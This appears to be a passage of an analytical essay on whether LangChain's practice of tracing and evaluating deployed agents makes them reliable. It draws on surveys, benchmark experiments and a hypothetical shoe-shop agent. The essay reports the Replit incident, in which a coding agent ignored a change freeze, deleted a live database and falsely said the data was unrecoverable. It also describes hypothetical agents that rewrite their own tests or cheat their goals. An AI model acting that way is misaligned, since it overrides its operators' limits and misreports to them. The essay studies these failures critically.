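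Tannyhill writes that LangChain is working towards having "well-understood issue types resolve without human review". This would save time but remove an independent check. Engine drafts the fix, the evaluator and the expected answers, so one misunderstanding could affect all three. If customers gave a thumbs-down whenever the shoe shop's agent offered an exchange, Engine might treat the shop's policy as a fault. It could then tell the agent to refund at once and write tests that the new behaviour would pass.

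### Should customers find the errors?

LangChain advises teams to "test reasonably, ship to learn what actually matters". Trivedy (2026), who leads applied research at LangChain, likewise starts from a working agent rather than a perfect one in *Improving Agents Is a Data Mining Problem*. Lyft's experience supports the advice, because more testing with the same polite simulated customers would not have exposed the problem.

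One objection is that users are harmed by the failures developers learn from. A customer whose refund goes astray may never have agreed to test the agent. The method is also poor at catching rare, severe failures. If the shop's agent did something disastrous in one conversation out of 10,000, a trial of 300 conversations would have about a 3% chance of revealing it. At 1,000 conversations a day, the disaster would happen about once every ten days. Engine would be of limited help because it looks mainly for recurring failures, and even a single disaster may be unacceptable.

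A well-known failure of this kind happened in July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent also told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

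Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its system for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes. In one sense this is the cycle LangChain describes, since a failure in production led to a better product, but Replit could have foreseen that an agent with access to live data might damage it. Separating development from production is an old precaution in software, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do.

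LangChain's advice is therefore much easier to defend when errors do little harm, such as a clumsy reply to a customer who wants an exchange. The shoe shop can reasonably learn from real customers how they ask for exchanges, but it should limit refund sizes and the agent's access to customer records before launch.

### First drafts and human approval

Chase himself says long-running agents are best used for first drafts, which is more cautious than the slogan. He gave Sequoia Capital the example of customer support at the payments company Klarna, where an agent prepares a report on a case before a human employee takes it over.

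In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, Chase describes four ways for a person to step in when an agent takes actions. The person can approve or reject an action, edit it, answer a question when the agent is stuck, or return to an earlier step and change what happened there. He calls the last of these "time travel". LangGraph supports all four by saving the agent's state at each step, so the agent can stop before issuing a refund, for example, and wait a second or a day for an answer.

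A pause of this kind is much stronger than the instruction Replit's agent had, which was only text that the model could fail to follow. If the shop's code holds every refund until an employee clicks a button, the model cannot issue one by ignoring its prompt. The pause only protects against actions that go through it, so the agent must have no other way to send money.

Drafts work best when they have no effect until someone accepts them and when checking them takes less effort than doing the work. A developer can check a short code change by reading it and running the tests, but checking a long research report may mean repeating much of the research. A reviewer in a hurry may correct the report's style and miss a wrong number.

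Approval is harder to sustain when there are many actions. If the shop received 1,000 refund requests a day and an employee spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take about 33 hours, or a full day's work for about four people. The shop could approve small refunds automatically and send only those above $100 to an employee. It would have to accept some small mistakes, which it could look for later by checking a sample. Pausing for approval also suits an email agent better than a chat agent because, as Chase notes, people in a chat expect a quick reply.

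A person has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it. Time travel can return an agent to the step before it sent an email, but it can't unsend the email. Reviewers also miss mistakes, as the shop's employee did with three of the seven oversized refunds. Approval is still worthwhile for a rare and serious action if the reviewer has time to examine it and can see exactly what it will affect. If irreversible actions are too frequent for that, the shop needs limits in code that keep any single mistake small, or it should not give the agent the tool.

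## What evidence is there that the practice makes agents reliable?

LangChain's December post claims, "The faster you move through this cycle, the more reliable your agent becomes." The cycle is meant to close the gap between prototype and production that Chase (2025) described in his conference talk *3 ingredients for building reliable enterprise agents*.

According to the interview summary in TBPN Digest's *LangChain raises $125M at $1.25B valuation to build the reliability layer* (2025), Chase called the move from roughly 80% reliability to more than 99% the defining challenge of the decade. An agent that is 80% reliable fails one task in five, so reaching 99% means removing 19 of every 20 failures. Chase expected progress to come from better models, better evaluation tools and interfaces that keep a person involved. Three months later, he told Sequoia Capital that agents "aren't reliable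 to nine nines", a standard that allows one failure in a billion.

### What agent builders report

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports on a public survey that drew 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. About 57% of respondents had agents in production, up from 51% in LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024). Quality, which covered accuracy, consistency, tone and compliance with company policy, was a top barrier for 32%. Slow responses came next, at 20%. About 89% had some form of observability, but only 52% ran offline evals and 37% ran online ones.

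LangChain published some of these figures both for all respondents and for those with agents in production. Together they imply approximate figures for everyone else:

| Practice | Agents in production | No agents in production (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Some observability | 94% | 82% |
| Online evals | 45% | 27% |
| No evals at all | 23% | 38% |

Teams with live agents do more of what LangChain recommends, but this does not show that the practices helped them put agents into production. A team can run evals on live traffic only after its agent is live. Company size may also matter. 67% of organisations with more than 10,000 employees had agents in production, compared with 50% of those with fewer than 100, and large organisations can more easily afford monitoring. The survey also did not measure how often agents failed.

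The change between the two surveys is also hard to interpret. The share of respondents using offline evals rose from about 40% to 52%, yet quality remained the most common barrier. The evals may have done little, or teams with better agents may have moved on to harder work. Different people answered each survey, and 63% of the later group worked in technology.

Amplify, a venture firm that has invested in LangChain, published a more recent survey. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports that teams are letting agents change data as well as read it, and that cost, evaluation and maintenance increasingly limit what teams can build. By contrast, LangChain had found that cost was becoming less of a concern.

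### An academic study of deployed agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a study from outside LangChain. The researchers collected 306 survey responses and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main analysis covers the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

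These agents had limited autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always checks the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. The model has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order.

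People also did much of the checking. Among 31 respondents, 74% used human review to evaluate their agents, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team with an LLM judge combined it with human review, for example by sending an expert the answers that the judge scored with low confidence. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

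Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. According to the interviews, teams get agents into production despite reliability problems partly by limiting the damage an agent can do. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers. Other teams test an agent's changes in an isolated environment first, or release the agent only to employees, who can spot errors more easily.

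LangChain's cycle appears in the study too. Teams in several industries started with a small set of questions and correct answers, collected real user interactions and added cases with experts' help. But restricting the agent seems to have been at least as important as refining it. For example, the shoe shop's limit on refunds would reduce losses from the first day, before anyone had read a trace.

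Neither survey can separate the effects of these choices. Suppose 90% of teams with successful agents kept traces. That would suggest traces help if only 30% of teams with failed agents kept them, but not if 90% did. Pan and colleagues studied agents that had already reached a pilot, and recruited many participants through professional networks. They present their results as qualitative evidence of how teams work rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

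An A/B test could provide better evidence. The shoe shop could randomly send half its refund emails to the old version of the agent and half to the revised one, using the same model for both, and compare the share of wrong refunds. Many companies already run A/B tests, so some probably have unpublished results of this kind.

### LangChain's examples and its commercial interest

The December post says LangChain has watched "thousands of teams" struggle with agents, and names Clay, Vanta, LinkedIn and Cloudflare as companies that succeeded. It describes some of their agents, such as Clay's, which research sales prospects and update customer records, and LinkedIn's, which rank job candidates. But it gives no failure rates from before or after the companies adopted the cycle, and no examples of teams that followed it and failed.

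LangChain had listed Clay and Cloudflare among its customers in its October funding announcement, along with Replit, whose agent had deleted a live database three months earlier. Replit's inclusion shows how much the impression of reliability depends on which customers a company names, though it does not implicate LangChain's tools in the deletion.

LangChain also sells the tools it recommends. According to TBPN Digest, Chase identified testing and evaluation as the main point at which users of the free packages start paying. The December post and the survey report both end by promoting LangSmith. This gives LangChain a reason to publicise successes that involve tracing and evals, so experiments that outsiders can check deserve more weight than its examples. The advice could still be right, and a company that works with many agent builders may well notice useful patterns.

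### A test with the model held fixed

LangChain ran one such experiment on its own coding agent. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how the company raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The benchmark has 89 tasks in areas such as debugging, machine learning and biology, and a program checks the results.

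The team stored a trace of every run in LangSmith. Several agents then looked for errors in the traces, another agent combined their findings, and the team used the findings to change the harness:

- The agent often wrote a solution, reread it, decided it looked fine and stopped. New instructions told it to plan, build, test and fix its work, and the harness reminded it to check the result before finishing.
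- At the start of each task, the harness now listed the available folders and tools, so the agent did not have to search for them.
- The agent received warnings when time was running out.
- Some traces contained ten or more small variations on the same failed approach. After repeated edits to one file, the harness suggested that the agent reconsider its plan.

The team also changed how much computation the model spent on reasoning. When it used the highest setting throughout, the agent ran out of time on many tasks and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% at the next setting down. The final version used the highest setting for planning and checking and the lower one for the work in between.

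This is much better evidence than a customer's success story, because a better model cannot explain the improvement. Still, Trivedy does not report how much each change contributed, and the reasoning setting alone could move the score by almost ten points. The gain is about 12 tasks. If each version had run once on a different set of 89 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about zero to 28 points, though using the same tasks for both makes the comparison more precise.

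A bigger concern is that the team appears to have tuned the agent on the same tasks it used for the final score. Trivedy warns against changes that help with one task and harm others, but mentions no separate set of unseen tasks. Some changes also fit the benchmark unusually well. The prompt told the agent that automatic tests would check its work, and Trivedy acknowledges that real coding rarely has such strict time limits. The experiment supports reading traces and revising the harness, but did not test LangChain's advice to learn from real users after release.

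Results from other teams suggest that the harness matters beyond this one case. Vaughan (2026), in *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench*, gives later scores for two other combinations of model and harness:

| Harness | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, at the start | GPT-5.2-Codex | 52.8% | Trivedy |
| LangChain, after the changes | GPT-5.2-Codex | 66.5% | Trivedy |
| LangChain, an earlier version | Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | Trivedy |
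| Meta-Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | Vaughan |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% | Vaughan |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost 17 points higher in Meta-Harness than in LangChain's earlier harness, which nobody had tuned for it. Different teams ran these tests, so some of the gap may come from differences in testing. Hightower (2026), in *LangChain's Harness Engineering*, notes that LangChain's 66.5% put it fifth on the February 2026 leaderboard, ahead of the agent Terminus 2, which used a newer model. Hightower concludes that the harness "can matter more than the model". That is true of some pairs of agents, but most of the leading entries used newer models.

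NVIDIA reports a similar result for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. Without retraining, the model matched the highest-scoring closed models on business tasks at a tenth of the cost when used with a version of Deep Agents tuned for it. In the announcement, Chase attributes better agents to continued work on everything around the model. However, the benchmark was LangChain's own, and both companies had a product to promote.

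### Does the agent succeed every time?

A higher benchmark score does not necessarily mean more consistent behaviour. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed all five times only about a third of the time. The chance of at least one success overstates how reliable the agent is for a customer who needs a refund and gets only one attempt.

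Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured agent reliability directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task they used from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks and left out 24 in which earlier work had found errors. They also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random to see how well the agents coped.

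For each task, they calculated consistency from *p*, the share of runs that succeeded:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The researchers averaged these scores across tasks. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

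The formula makes progress look slower than it might seem to a user. An agent that fails a task in all five runs also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. If a better model solves that task half the time, the consistency score falls to zero even though the agent is more useful. The overall score also leaves out safety, where the newest models did much better. They broke fewer of the rules in τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

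Unlike Trivedy, who changed the harness and kept the same model, Rabanser and colleagues compared different models using one harness for each benchmark. Their results suggest that better models do not automatically make an agent consistent, but do not show that better engineering would. They acknowledge that another harness could produce different results. Running LangChain's original and improved coding agents many times on unseen tasks would test more directly whether better engineering improves consistency.

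### Better models or better engineering?

The strongest reason to credit models is how quickly agents have improved. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

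The index scores a whole agent, so harnesses may account for part of the rise, but it would be hard to attribute most of it to them. The best score grew more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the changes to LangChain's harness raised its agent's score by about a quarter. The benchmarks are too different for an exact comparison, but a team that only adopted each new model would probably have seen large gains on many tasks.

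Chase's own account suggests that better models made the rest of agent engineering possible. In a March 2026 podcast interview with VentureBeat, he said that AutoGPT, an early agent that became hugely popular and then faded, had the same basic architecture as today's best agents. But the models of the time could not run reliably in a loop, he said, and they worked too poorly inside the harness for developers to improve it properly.

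Chase still thinks better models are not enough. He told VentureBeat that harnesses must evolve as models improve, and again blamed agents' failures on poor context. He overstates the role of context, since AutoGPT failed because its models were weak. But a model can only use the information it receives. Someone would still have to tell a more capable model in the shoe shop's agent that the shop prefers exchanges.

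New models can also break agents that already work. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because their prompts and tests depended on how those models behaved. Datadog found that 22% of its customers in the study were still using GPT-4o in March 2026. Whatever the cause of the progress, evals are useful because a team can use them to check whether an upgrade has improved its own agent.

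Some of the engineering will probably not last. Trivedy expects guards against problems such as repeated failed attempts to become unnecessary as models improve. In *New context engineering challenges in late 2026*, a LangChain post of 2 November 2026, Chase writes that developers seem to be converging on one architecture, in which an LLM runs in a loop, calls tools and works in an isolated environment. He partly agrees with engineers who told him that the hard problems are solved, and lists standard techniques such as summarising long conversations and moving large tool results out of the model's context.

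But Chase describes new problems with agents that run continuously and act without waiting for a request. They have to decide what to remember and when to interrupt the user, and they have to keep track of work that other agents have not finished. They also need goals they cannot satisfy by cheating. For example, an agent told to remove every bug from a program might delete the program. Chase says that neither LangChain nor the rest of the industry necessarily has general solutions to these problems.
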